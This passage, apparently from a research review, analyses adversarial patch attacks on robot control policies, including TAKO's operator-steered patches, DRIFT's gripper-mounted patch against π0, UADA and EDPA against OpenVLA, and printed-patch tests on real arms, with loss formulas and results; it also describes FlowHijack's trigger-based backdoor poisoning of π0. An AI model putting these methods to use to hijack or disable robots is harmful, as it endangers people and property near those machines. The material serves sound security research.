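SimNav is the most informative case because its patches often steered the robot the wrong way, yet the operators never failed. An operator who sees the robot turn the wrong way can hold the key longer or press another one. The real-robot trials are a weaker test of imprecise patches. All 40 used flow matching, for which the patches were right 97.3% of the time. The other two samplers, for which the rate was about 75%, were not tested on the real robot.

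### Why matching a displaced goal fails

A more obvious way to redirect a robot is to copy what its own policy would do if the goal were elsewhere. Yin and colleagues call this target-policy matching. They move the goal in direction $c$, record the policy's response $\bar a^c=\pi(o^{\text{shift}_c})$, and optimize a patch that produces the same actions in the original scene:

$$\delta_c^{\text{match}}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big\|\pi(o,\delta)-\bar a^c\big\|_2^2.$$

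This method scored 0 of 40 on all four tasks. To find the cause on PushT, the researchers moved the drawn target in each of four directions and ran the policy without a patch. The policy again succeeded in 0 of 40 attempts, and its actions were nearly identical wherever the target was. All 200 demonstrations had used the same target pose, so the policy had never needed to use the target's position. The four reference chunks were therefore almost the same, and so were the motions the four patches produced.

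A fixed reference would also become outdated. An action that leads toward the target from one position may lead past it from another, so small errors accumulate as the robot moves. An experiment on PushT isolated this effect by using TAKO's own patches and varying only how the attacker applied them. In the open-loop condition, one patch stayed on for 150 steps, or about 19 predictions. In the closed-loop condition, an operator could switch patches to keep the disc on course. Over ten paired trials per direction, the disc's sideways drift grew quickly in the open-loop condition and stayed low in the closed-loop condition. The difference was statistically significant in every direction (p < 0.02).

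One would expect sideways drift from the directional loss. On PushT, where the workspace is 512 pixels wide, a patch shifted the actions by 146 pixels on average along the commanded axis, while the total shift was 172.5 pixels. Treating these as a leg and the hypotenuse of a right triangle gives a sideways component of roughly 90 pixels. Such imprecise patches are usable because the operator corrects for the drift.

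The difference between 40 successes and none could come from TAKO's different loss, its human operator, or both. Giving an operator the four matching patches would have separated the two effects, although the patches would hardly have helped the operator on PushT, where all four produce the same motion.

Yin and colleagues go too far in calling target-policy matching fundamentally incompatible with reaching an attacker's goal. The references failed because these policies could pursue only one goal, whereas a policy that follows instructions can supply valid references for several. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses such references in a method called TRACO. The method also deals with stale references by recomputing the target actions during optimization at the states the robot reaches under the current patch.

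The attacked policy could pick up a toy bee on request with a 100% success rate and a watch with a 93.3% success rate. With a printed TRACO patch on the wall, a real SO-101 arm told to pick up the bee took the watch in 8 of 15 trials, against 4 of 15 with a baseline patch. Fifteen trials per condition are too few to establish that TRACO is better than the baseline, but they show that target matching can redirect a robot without an operator when the policy can already do the other task.

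### Does repeated denoising wash out the patch?

Since every denoising step uses the same corrupted image features, running more steps should not remove a patch's effect.

Yin and colleagues tested this on PushT by varying the number of DDIM steps.

| Denoising steps | Shifts in the commanded direction | Mean shift along the axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 52.3 pixels |
| 3 | 97% | 140.4 pixels |
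| 5 | 98% | 143.8 pixels |
| 10 | 98% | 146.1 pixels |
| 20 | 98% | 151.7 pixels |

The shift grows by 8% between 3 and 20 steps, so extra steps don't appear to weaken it. However, the paper describes these as the steps used while optimizing the patch. If the policy itself always ran with the default ten, the table mainly shows that three steps are enough to make a good patch and one is too few.

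The comparison between samplers fills part of this gap. On PushT, the patches shifted the actions in the intended direction in 98.5% of cases under DDPM with 100 steps and in 99.0% under DDIM with a few steps. These figures measure only the direction of the shift, so a long denoising chain might still shrink it somewhat, though it evidently does not cancel it.

### Size, contrast and position

Steering takes a larger patch than the one Chen and colleagues used to disrupt the Can task, which covered 4% of the image. On PushT, TAKO's steering effect weakens quickly as the patch shrinks. The last column shows results from a separate check in which a human operator used patches of the three smaller sizes.

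| Patch size (pixels) | Share of image | Correct direction | Mean shift | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 2.8% | 79% | 37.1 pixels | Could not steer |
| 32 × 32 | 11% | 94% | 97.8 pixels | Could steer, but the task was difficult |
| 48 × 48 | 25% | 98% | 146.1 pixels | Could steer and complete the task |
| 64 × 64 | 44% | 99% | 213.7 pixels | Not tested |
| 96 × 96 | 100% | 100% | 294.5 pixels | Not tested |

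The smallest patch pushes in the intended direction more often than the SimNav patches do, but an operator could not steer with it because its pushes were too weak. The directional success rate is therefore a poor measure of control without the size of the shift.

The 48-pixel patch shifted the actions more when it was allowed more contrast, though most of the gain came between limits of 16 and 64 brightness levels. The shift was 13.4 pixels at 16 levels, 146.1 at the default of 64, and 187.1 with no limit. A printed patch could use the full range of its ink, so the contrast limit makes the digital test slightly harder for the attacker than a physical one would be.

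Yin and colleagues tested 32-pixel patches for the command "right" at different positions. The mean shift was 119.7 pixels at the right edge, 96.6 at the centre, 87.7 at the bottom right, 29.1 at the top edge and 6.4 at the top left, though 89% of the top-left shifts were in the commanded direction. They describe the centre as the best position regardless of direction, but the right edge produced a larger shift in this test, and they report no position results for other directions.

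The policy also receives the disc's position as input, but replacing the true value with a fixed or random one changed the shift by no more than 6%. At least on PushT, then, an accurate position reading does little to protect the policy from a patch.

### From the camera stream to a printed patch

RealNav used a real robot, but the operator's program inserted the patch digitally into the live video, at the same place in every frame. The patch therefore never changed size or angle as the robot moved, nothing passed in front of it, and lighting never altered its colours. An attacker with that much access could also alter the whole frame, which doubled the shift on PushT. Restricting the attack to a patch is useful mainly as a step toward a physical attack, which would have to work despite these changes.

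If a camera sees 90 degrees across, a sheet 1 metre away must be 1 metre wide to span half the image, and its share of the image would change as the robot moved. A sticker on the lens or a display that moves with the robot would avoid this. Yin and colleagues used a form of EOT, but they averaged only over the policy's random starting noise, and using eight noise samples instead of one made no difference. They did not train the PushT patches for changes in distance, angle or lighting.

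**Occlusion.** In PushT, the digital patch lies on top of the image. A printed patch would lie on the table, where the disc and the block would cover parts of it during the task. Opaque paper would also hide any markings beneath it.

A printed patch shows only one pattern, but TAKO needs four that the attacker can exchange between predictions. Earlier work on drones and cars offers ways to do this. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, mounted printed patches on the sides of an attacking drone, which turned to show the right one to a victim drone trained to follow a person. The attacker chose the patch and its own position from the victim's current and desired positions, so this was already a physical feedback loop. Control was loose, with the victim straying from the attacker's intended path by 0.47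 m on average, compared with 0.57 m when it simply followed a person. With both the person and the attacker present, the error was 0.34 m, but the person's route happened to help. Air resistance on the patches limited the attacking drone's speed.

A screen can switch faster. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, put one on a moving vehicle and trained a separate network to predict how its images would look to the victim's camera. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, published four months before TAKO, replaced the human operator as well. Their system, JackZebra, drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows patches on a rear screen. It has five patches, for steering angles from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A rear camera tracks the victim, and the software computes a correction

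$$\Delta\phi=-k_l\,l-k_\theta\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $l$ is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's route, $\Delta\theta$ is its heading error, and $k_l$ and $k_\theta$ set the strength of the response. The screen shows the patch whose angle is closest to $\Delta\phi$.

In simulation, JackZebra brought two different driving models to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes each. Only about three quarters of the patch switches changed the steering in the intended direction, so feedback again made up for imprecise patches. Lighting and weather were harder to correct for. Across 14 conditions tested on one route, the attack fell short in two with heavy rain and one in which low sun reflected off the lead vehicle and changed the patch's apparent colours. Sun and colleagues also steered a small real car with patches on a phone screen, at an average of 20.5 degrees left and 13.1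 degrees right in one room. That test shows that the patches work through a real camera, but it followed a preset sequence of patches, so the feedback loop remains untested outside simulation.

The closest result on a real arm is an on/off switch. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, printed a patch for a Franka arm that was putting bread in a basket under one fixed camera. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. They demonstrated this with one command at a time and did not report a success rate. TAKO assumes access to the policy's weights throughout, but in simulation Han and colleagues also built patches using only the actions the policy returned, with a default of about 205,000 queries per patch.

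An arm also needs more commands than a disc on a plane. OpenVLA's seven action dimensions cover the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it is open. An attacker who used one patch for each direction along each dimension would need 14 patches. Preparing them would take less than three hours at ten minutes each, but the operator would have to combine them quickly enough to line up a grasp and close the gripper at the right moment. PushT has no grasping, no height and no rotation of the tool, so TAKO's perfect score there doesn't show whether a person could control an arm this way.

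## Attacks on flow-matching policies and the patch on the gripper

A patch attached to a robot's hand moves with the wrist camera, so it can stay in view and remain the same size in the image throughout a task. In *DRIFT*, Hoseong Tae and Jong-Seok Lee cover part of the gripper in the wrist camera's image with one small pattern and keep it there for every task. They try to make π0 and its successor π0.5, both flow-matching VLAs, fail the task in any way.

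Flow-matching policies had a reputation for robustness. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several VLAs under 17 kinds of disturbance and found π0 much more robust than OpenVLA. Tae and Lee call this robustness largely illusory. The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues used ordinary image disturbances, such as blur, dead pixels and colour changes, which nobody had optimized against the policy.

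### From noise to action

To train a flow-matching policy, developers mix a demonstrated action chunk $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon,$$

and teach the network to predict the velocity $A-\varepsilon$, which points straight from the noise to the chunk. When the policy runs, it has only the noise and follows the predicted velocities to a finished chunk. π0 does this in ten steps, $k=0$ to $9$.

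The first step relies on the observation more than any other. At $\tau=0$ the chunk is pure noise and reveals nothing about the right action, so the best possible prediction is

$$v^{*}(\varepsilon,o)=\mathbb{E}[A\mid o]-\varepsilon,$$

the average demonstrated chunk for observation $o$, minus the noise. At later steps, the half-formed chunk itself indicates where the motion is heading.

Tae and Lee optimize the patch $\delta$ to change this first prediction as much as possible:

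$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{o}\big\|v_\theta(\varepsilon,o^{+})-v_\theta(\varepsilon,o)\big\|^2,$$

where $o^{+}$ is the observation with the patch pasted into the wrist image. The noise is the same in both terms, so the patch in effect changes the network's first guess at the average action. "Attacking only the first step" describes this loss. During a rollout the patch stays in the image, and the image conditions all ten steps.

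The patch for π0 measures 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist image. It starts as uniform grey and goes through 500 PGD updates on 696 wrist-camera frames from unattacked rollouts, all from the Spatial suite. Each update needs one pass through the velocity network instead of ten.

### Why more steps make a weaker patch

Tae and Lee first optimized patches against one step at a time. Patches aimed at any of steps 0 to 5 made essentially every task fail, while those aimed at step 6 or later had almost no effect. The first step is therefore no more vulnerable than the next five. They chose it mainly because it needs the least computation, since reaching a later step means running all the earlier ones.

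When they summed the loss over several early steps, the attack became weaker. They blame conflicting gradients. Let $g_k$ be the direction in pixel space that most increases the disturbance at step $k$. The directions for neighbouring steps roughly agree, but $g_0$ and $g_9$ have a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so a pixel change that increases the disturbance at one step tends to reduce it at the other. The ratio

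$$R=\frac{\big\|\sum_k g_k\big\|}{\sum_k\|g_k\|}$$

measures how much survives the summing. It equals 1 when all the gradients point the same way and 0 when they cancel.

A follow-up experiment tested the explanation using PCGrad, a multi-task learning technique. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes the component of one that opposes the other.

| Steps in the loss | Attack success, main test | $R$ | Follow-up: plain sum | Follow-up: PCGrad |
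|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 99.8% | 1.00 | – | – |
| First 3 | 77.5% | 0.94 | 92% | 100% |
| First 5 | 79.7% | 0.88 | 77% | 100% |
| All 10 | – | 0.45 | 14.9% | 30.9% |

The PCGrad results are good evidence that gradient conflict weakens the attack, but they don't show that it explains the whole loss of strength, because the ten-step attack stays weak even with PCGrad. The ratio $R$ is also a poor guide to that loss. With three steps, the gradient keeps 94% of its length, yet the main test shows a drop of 22 percentage points. PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a shorter gradient pointing the same way would produce the same update. If conflict matters, it must be because it turns the gradient in a worse direction.

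Tae and Lee also argue that an early error cascades through the remaining steps. They take this idea from *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes π0 on poisoned data so that a trigger, such as an upside-down cup, redirects the velocity while $\tau$ is between 0 and 0.4. That attack needs a fairly wide window. Tae and Lee attribute the difference from the patch attack to the fact that a backdoor attacker has to train a new velocity field into the weights, while a patch attacker only has to find pixels that disturb the existing one. A simpler reason may also be that the backdoored network returns to nearly normal velocities after the window closes, whereas a patch keeps corrupting every step.

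The evidence for a cascade is mixed. When Tae and Lee let the patch act at one early step and used clean images for the others, the disturbance to the velocity first shrank and then grew about threefold. But a difference in velocity can also be a correction, because if only one chunk suits the observation, an ideal velocity field pulls a displaced chunk back toward it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies attacks on a model's stored weights, measured this damping. A small random change to the starting noise changed the final actions by only 0.16 to 0.38 times as much in π0, and by 0.04 to 0.22 times in π0.5. An optimized disturbance may survive better than a random one, but DRIFT doesn't need amplification to work, because its patch is present at all ten steps.

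### Results on LIBERO

Tae and Lee divide the fall in success rate by the success rate without a patch, so that only failures caused by the patch count. Each figure below is an average over three runs of 100 rollouts per suite. As baselines, they re-implemented two existing attacks, UADA, which pushes the final action chunk away from the one produced without a patch, and EDPA, which disturbs the image encoder's features.

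| Policy and patch | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, random, 32 px | 0.7% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 8.8% |
| π0, UADA, 32 px | 11.6% | 12.0% | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| π0, EDPA, 64 px | 23.1% | 28.2% | 18.7% | 31.0% |
| π0, DRIFT, 32 px | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.6% |
| π0.5, random, 64 px | 4.3% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| π0.5, UADA, 64 px | 34.7% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 31.1% |
| π0.5, EDPA, 64 px | 0.3% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
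| π0.5, DRIFT, 64 px | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |

Covering the same part of the gripper with a random patch does almost no harm, so nearly all the damage comes from the adversarial pattern. This control was less conclusive in several of the Diffusion Policy experiments. The adversarial patch also works on three suites whose frames were not used to train it.

The comparison with UADA is less clear than the averages suggest. On π0.5, UADA's attack success rate on Spatial was 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 across the three runs, so one run must have caused most tasks to fail while the other two caused few failures. A loss on the final action can evidently find a strong patch, but not reliably within 500 updates.

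In five Spatial rollouts that Tae and Lee examined, the patched policy closed the gripper within the first seven control steps. The clean policy closed it around step 46, once it had reached the bowl. With the patch, the arm kept moving, by 41 cm on average, but its closest approach to the object averaged 19 cm. The robot executes five actions between camera observations, so the first or second prediction had already spoiled the grasp. The demonstrations would also rarely contain a closed gripper far from any object, which may make recovery harder. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the patch's continued presence.

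The patch changed π0's actions less than one might expect from the failures. Averaged over all action dimensions, it moved them by 8.5% of the largest possible deviation, compared with 3.6% for a random patch. Inverting only the gripper command and leaving the other six dimensions unchanged would give about 14%.

A patch optimized on either π0 or π0.5 transfers poorly to the other. Attack success from π0 to π0.5 was 0.4% at 32 pixels and 8.9% at 64, and from π0.5 to π0 it was 24.7%. Patch size and placement may affect transfer as well as the loss. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, a 25 cm patch optimized on another policy with DRIFT's loss and laid in the scene cut π0's task success to 34.75%, compared with 76.25% for a random patch.

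### Attacking the whole flow

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about how many steps to attack. They alter the entire camera image faintly and compute a new perturbation each time π0.5 makes a prediction, using 40 PGD updates. Leaving out some auxiliary terms, they maximize

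$$J=\sum_{h=1}^{5}\omega_h\big\|a_h^{\text{adv}}-a_h^{\text{clean}}\big\|+\frac{w}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|v_k^{\text{adv}}-v_k^{\text{clean}}\big\|.$$

The first sum covers the five actions the robot will execute before it takes a new observation. The second covers the velocities at every flow step (five in their version of π0.5). The weight $w$ grows as the attack moves the actions further. Their control sets $w$ to zero and keeps everything else the same, which isolates the velocities' contribution.

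| Limit per pixel | Drop in success: actions only | Drop in success: with velocities | Action shift: actions only | Action shift: with velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 2/255 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| 1/255 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

These figures come from one Spatial task, with eight or nine random seeds per row. On two other tasks, the velocity term again shifted the actions more. At the 2/255 limit, it increased the drop in success from 0.22 to 0.35 on one task and from 0.43 to 0.47 on the other. At 1/255, neither attack had much effect.

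The larger action shift is well supported, with p-values of 0.004 or less on the main task, but Pan and colleagues report no significance test for task failure. They also kept the step size at 0.007 throughout. If the step size uses the same pixel scale as the limits, one step is larger than the 1/255 limit (0.0039), so the search was coarsest at the limit where the velocity term seemed to help most.

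They describe the work as a simulation study of one policy under digital perturbations, and say that it doesn't establish how other flow-matching policies or real robots would behave. They also don't treat a larger action shift as a measure of physical danger.

The two findings are compatible because the teams ran different comparisons. Pan and colleagues show that targeting the final actions plus all velocities works better than targeting the final actions alone. Tae and Lee show that targeting the first velocity works better than targeting a sum of several. Nobody tried the first velocity alone in the whole-image attack. Since the velocity term in that attack includes the first velocity, it could account for much of the gain.

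A perturbation that covers the whole image and only has to fit the current frame is also much easier to optimize than a small patch that has to work on hundreds of frames. This may be why attacks using a loss on final actions nearly always succeeded with a full-image perturbation of 3/255 but usually failed with a patch.

However, a universal perturbation can be trained through the whole flow. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked world action models, which are robot policies that couple their actions to a learned prediction of how the scene will change. They trained a single whole-image perturbation, limited to 4/255, by tracing gradients through every denoising step, much as TAKO does for its steering patches. On the FastWAM model, it cut success on all four LIBERO suites from 94–99% to zero, while random noise of the same strength left success at 52–95%. Their loss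 pulls one action dimension toward a fixed extreme value, whereas DRIFT's loss accepts a disturbance in any direction. The shared target may keep the gradients from working against each other.

### What the gripper mount changes

Mounting the patch on the gripper removes, for the wrist camera, the changes in distance and angle that weaken a flat patch on the table. If $X$ is a point on the patch, measured from the gripper, then its positions in the two images are

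$$x_{\text{wrist}}=\mathrm{proj}_w\big(T_{wg}X\big),\qquad x_{\text{fixed}}(t)=\mathrm{proj}_f\big(T_{fb}\,T_{bg}(q_t)\,X\big).$$

Here $T_{wg}$ converts gripper coordinates to wrist-camera coordinates, $T_{bg}(q_t)$ gives the gripper's pose relative to the robot's base at joint angles $q_t$, and $T_{fb}$ converts base coordinates to fixed-camera coordinates. Only the second expression depends on the joint angles, so the patch stays in the same place in the wrist camera's image as the arm moves. In the fixed camera's image, the patch moves, rotates and may disappear behind the hand.

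This also eases the closed-loop problem. When a gripper patch sends the arm off course, only the background becomes unfamiliar, and the policy cannot move the patch out of view. That helps explain why 696 frames from ordinary rollouts were enough, without random rotations or changes of scale.

A sticker stays in the same place in the wrist camera's image only if it is on a rigid part of the hand. On a finger, it would slide across the image as the gripper opens and closes, and an object in the gripper could hide it. Even on a rigid part, its lighting would vary as the wrist turns under a lamp or enters a shadow. DRIFT's simulation includes none of this, because the software overwrites the same square of pixels in every wrist image after the simulator renders it. π0 fails even though the other camera's image is unaltered and the policy receives correct joint positions. A real sticker might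 also appear in that second view, with unknown effects.

Tae and Lee describe the patch as a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide, but they report no printed version and no test on a real robot. In simulation, they limited how far each pixel could depart from grey, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attack success was 97% at a limit of 0.1, but at most 8.2% at 0.05. A faint pattern could therefore stop working if the printer or camera washed out its colours, though a full-contrast patch could lose more contrast before failing.

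The other test was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. At a quality setting of 50 or below, attack success fell to between 0% and 12% on Spatial, Goal and Object, and to roughly 20% on Long. Including compression when optimizing the patch raised success at that setting from 2% to only 28.7%. Printing a patch and viewing it through a lens blur it differently from JPEG, but they would probably also weaken a pattern that depends on fine detail, especially if the patch is a few centimetres from a camera focused on the table.

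## Printed patches against vision-language-action models on real robot arms

Tests on real robot arms show how much of a patch's effect remains after printing. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), Taowen Wang, Cheng Han and colleagues attacked OpenVLA first in simulation and then with a patch in front of a real arm. Tae and Lee later adapted UADA, one of the paper's methods, as a baseline for π0.

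### Attacking discrete action tokens

OpenVLA chooses each action value from 256 bins, so an attacker could treat the correct bin as a class label and lower its probability. But neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 on the model's normalized scale, so shifting the choice by one bin causes a misclassification while barely changing the arm's motion.

The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) takes the size of the error into account. For each attacked dimension $i$, it finds the end of the permitted range farthest from the correct action, $y_i^{\text{far}}$. It then replaces the model's hard choice of bin with an average over all bins, weighted by their probabilities $p_{i,b}$:

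$$\hat y_i=\sum_{b=1}^{256}p_{i,b}\,\frac{b}{256},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{i}\big(\hat y_i-y_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2.$$

The average changes smoothly with the pixels, so it has a usable gradient, unlike the choice of the most likely bin. Minimizing the loss pulls the action toward the far end of its range.

The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) treats the three position values as one arrow in space. If $y$ is the correct movement and $y'$ the movement under attack, it minimizes

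$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPA}}=\mathbb{E}\left[0.8\,\frac{y'\cdot y}{\|y'\|\,\|y\|}+0.2\,\frac{1}{\|y'-y\|}\right].$$

The first term is smallest when the arm moves in the opposite direction, and the second shrinks as the two movements grow apart.

The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss to make a bin the attacker chooses more likely. In the main tests the target is zero, which should stop the arm from moving along the attacked axis.

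All three attacks optimize a patch covering 5% of the image, randomly rotating and shearing it during optimization. Like DP-Attacker, they do not simulate perspective or changes in lighting.

### Simulated results

Taowen Wang and colleagues made one set of patches using simulated LIBERO-Long data and another using BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 real-robot demonstrations. They label the second set "physical", but the failure rates below all come from LIBERO simulations. Each rate is for attacks on the three position values, averaged over the four LIBERO suites with 500 rollouts per suite.

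| Patch | Made on simulated data | Made on real-robot data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Correct bin made less likely | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA, target zero | 100% | 86.6% |

With patches made on simulated data, UADA and the plain classifier attack both make nearly every task fail, so UADA has almost no advantage in failure rate, but it causes larger errors. When each attack targeted only the first position value, UADA moved it by 21.0% of the largest possible deviation, compared with 14.1% for the classifier attack. This extra strength also seems to matter when the patch comes from different data, since UADA is the only attack in the right-hand column that still reaches a 100% failure rate.

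Some action dimensions matter less than others. Holding one position value at zero caused more than 99% of rollouts to fail, but holding the rotation about the x-axis at zero caused only 67.6% to fail. Picking up a bowl often doesn't require that rotation, so the robot could still finish the task.

TMA controls the arm less tightly than these failure rates suggest. In the paper's supplement, patches made on simulated data aim the first position value at ±0.5 or ±1.0 instead of zero. The predictions missed the target by 0.05 to 0.13 on average, yet the robot still completed 12% to 26% of its tasks. An arm pushed steadily to one side could hardly do that, so the patch must have lost control of the arm in some rollouts.

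The simulation also made the attack easy. For each suite, the researchers chose a position where the patch covered neither the objects nor the robot. They pasted it there without rotation or shear, and the arm could never block it from view.

### The test on a UR10e arm

Taowen Wang and colleagues ran their physical test on a Universal Robots UR10e arm, with one fixed webcam viewing the scene from shoulder height. They ran 100 trials with a UADA patch in view. The main text describes three kinds of task, while the supplement lists four: moving a carrot onto a plate, moving corn onto a plate, moving the carrot into a bowl, and turning a pot the right way up. The average failure rate was 43%.

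That figure counts only cases in which OpenVLA could otherwise do the task. This restriction is meant to exclude failures unrelated to the patch, but some may remain. For example, if a policy succeeds in 70% of attempts at a given layout, and researchers select that layout after one success, the policy will still fail about 30% of later attempts without a patch. Repeating the selected cases without the patch would have measured this effect, but the paper reports no such repeat. If the patch was used in all 100 trials, sampling error alone gives a range of about 34% to 53%.

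The drop from 100% in simulation to 43% on the robot has several possible causes. The fixed camera kept the patch in one place in the image, but the printed colours, the viewing angle and the webcam all differed from the conditions the patch was optimized for, and the arm could now pass in front of it. These changes were all made at once, so the experiment can't show which of them weakened the attack.

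### Building a patch from the start of a run

UADA, UPA and TMA use recorded demonstrations of complete tasks. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues (a different team from Taowen Wang's) study what an attacker can do after watching only the beginning of a run. The attacker sees the first $K$ camera frames, with the robot's actions and gripper positions, and must then commit to one patch for the rest of the run. $K$ is between 10 and 40, while a LIBERO rollout may last 220 to 520 steps.

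The restriction applies to the run, and the attacker still has considerable access to the model. The method needs the model's gradients and its attention weights, which measure how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each part of the image.

It first uses those weights to place the patch on the 42-by-42-pixel square, about 3.5% of the image, that receives the most attention in the last observed frame. It then optimizes the patch's content with two losses.

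The semantic loss tries to detach nouns such as "bowl" from the objects they refer to. For each noun $n$ and frame $t$, let $c_{n,t}$ be the centre of the noun's attention on the clean image and $\hat c_{n,t}$ the centre with the patch. The loss rewards a large displacement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{n}\big\|\hat c_{n,t}-c_{n,t}\big\|^2.$$

The trajectory loss tries to make the motion jagged:

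1. Draw 100 random directions in space.
2. Extend the gripper's observed path along each direction and fit a smooth curve $r(t)$ through the result.
3. Compute the curvature, $\kappa=\|r'\times r''\|/\|r'\|^3$, which is large where the path bends sharply.
4. Keep the direction $d^*$ that produces the sharpest bend.
5. Optimize the patch so that the predicted movements $\hat m_t$ point that way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos(\hat m_t,d^*).$$

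The full objective is the semantic loss plus 12 times the trajectory loss. The table shows how often OpenVLA failed on LIBERO, with UADA restricted to the same frames and number of iterations.

| Suite | New attack, K = 10 | New attack, K = 30 | UADA, K = 10 | UADA, K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 33.4% | 73.8% | 21.1% | 57.4% |
| Object | 83.2% | 90.7% | 32.6% | 63.8% |
| Goal | 47.0% | 72.8% | 28.6% | 59.5% |
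| Long | 71.0% | 86.6% | 12.0% | 54.7% |

Thirty frames are enough for a strong attack, and using 40 did not improve it on average. Both losses contribute to the attack. With 30 frames on Spatial, the failure rate fell from 73.8% to 60.8% without the semantic loss and to 63.6% without the trajectory loss.

The UADA figures for Long look odd. Taowen Wang and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails 46.3% of Long tasks with no patch, so a useless patch should leave the rate near that. A rate of 12.0% would mean that UADA had made the policy much more reliable. The two papers' failure rates are probably not directly comparable, so the new attack's lead over UADA is less certain than it looks in the table.

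Speed is also a practical obstacle. Making one patch took 47 to 53 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 351 to 783 seconds when optimizing on a complete rollout. Even in the shorter time, a real arm would keep working, and the attacker would still have to print the patch. The method is therefore more useful if the attacker watches one run and attacks a later one.

### An 18 cm patch under an overhead camera

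Xiaofei Wang and colleagues printed a patch and tested it on a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm controlled by OpenVLA. They ran 50 trials per task with the patch and 50 without.

| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move the tiger from the red bowl to the grey bowl | 58% | 8% |

Successes fell from 36 to 6 and from 29 to 4, drops far too large to be due to chance. The team measured the policy's ordinary success rate separately, so the result also avoids the selection problem in the UR10e test.

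The physical arrangement was favourable to the attacker. The patch was 18 cm square and sat on a rigid support, roughly facing a fixed overhead camera. This removes most of the geometric difficulties of a printed patch:

- The camera doesn't move, so the patch keeps its size and position in the image.
- The patch faces the lens, so perspective hardly distorts it.
- The support keeps the paper flat, which prevents folds and reduces the chance of glare from a curled edge.

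The arm ran in a real closed loop and could still cover part of the patch. But the fixed camera made the attack easier, because the patch stayed in the same place in the image when the arm went off course. Mounting a patch on the gripper has much the same effect for a wrist camera. The team reports no tests at other angles or under changed lighting.

### Attacking only the encoders

The attacks above compute gradients through the whole model. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which computes them only through the encoders. A VLA's vision encoder divides the image into small tiles and turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A language encoder does the same for the words of the instruction. EDPA corrupts the embeddings without using the rest of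 the model, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the robot or of how the model represents actions.

Let $p_i$ be the embedding of tile $i$ in the clean image and $p'_i$ its embedding when the adversarial patch is present. The first loss, which the patch maximizes, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau)},$$

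where $N$ is the number of tiles and $\tau$ is a constant. The fraction is close to 1 when each clean tile resembles its own patched version more than any other tile. Maximizing the loss destroys that match.

The second loss measures how far the patch changes the similarity between tiles and words, with $w_j$ as the embedding of word token $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|.$$

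The attack gives the first loss a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second loss is computed from the word embeddings, so an attacker with access to only the vision encoder would have to drop it. This would weaken the attack little against π0, where raising the weight of the first loss made the attack stronger.

The failure rates below are averages over the four LIBERO suites for patches of 50 by 50 pixels. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster version of OpenVLA with a second camera.

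| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π0 | 15% | 19% | 46% |

OpenVLA cannot withstand an attack that makes no use of its actions. The other two models also use a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the additional view may help them, but the models differ in many other ways. For the two-camera models, the team pasted a separate patch into each camera's image because it could not work out how one physical patch would appear in both. Attacking both views with a single printed patch would be harder, and the team did no physical test.

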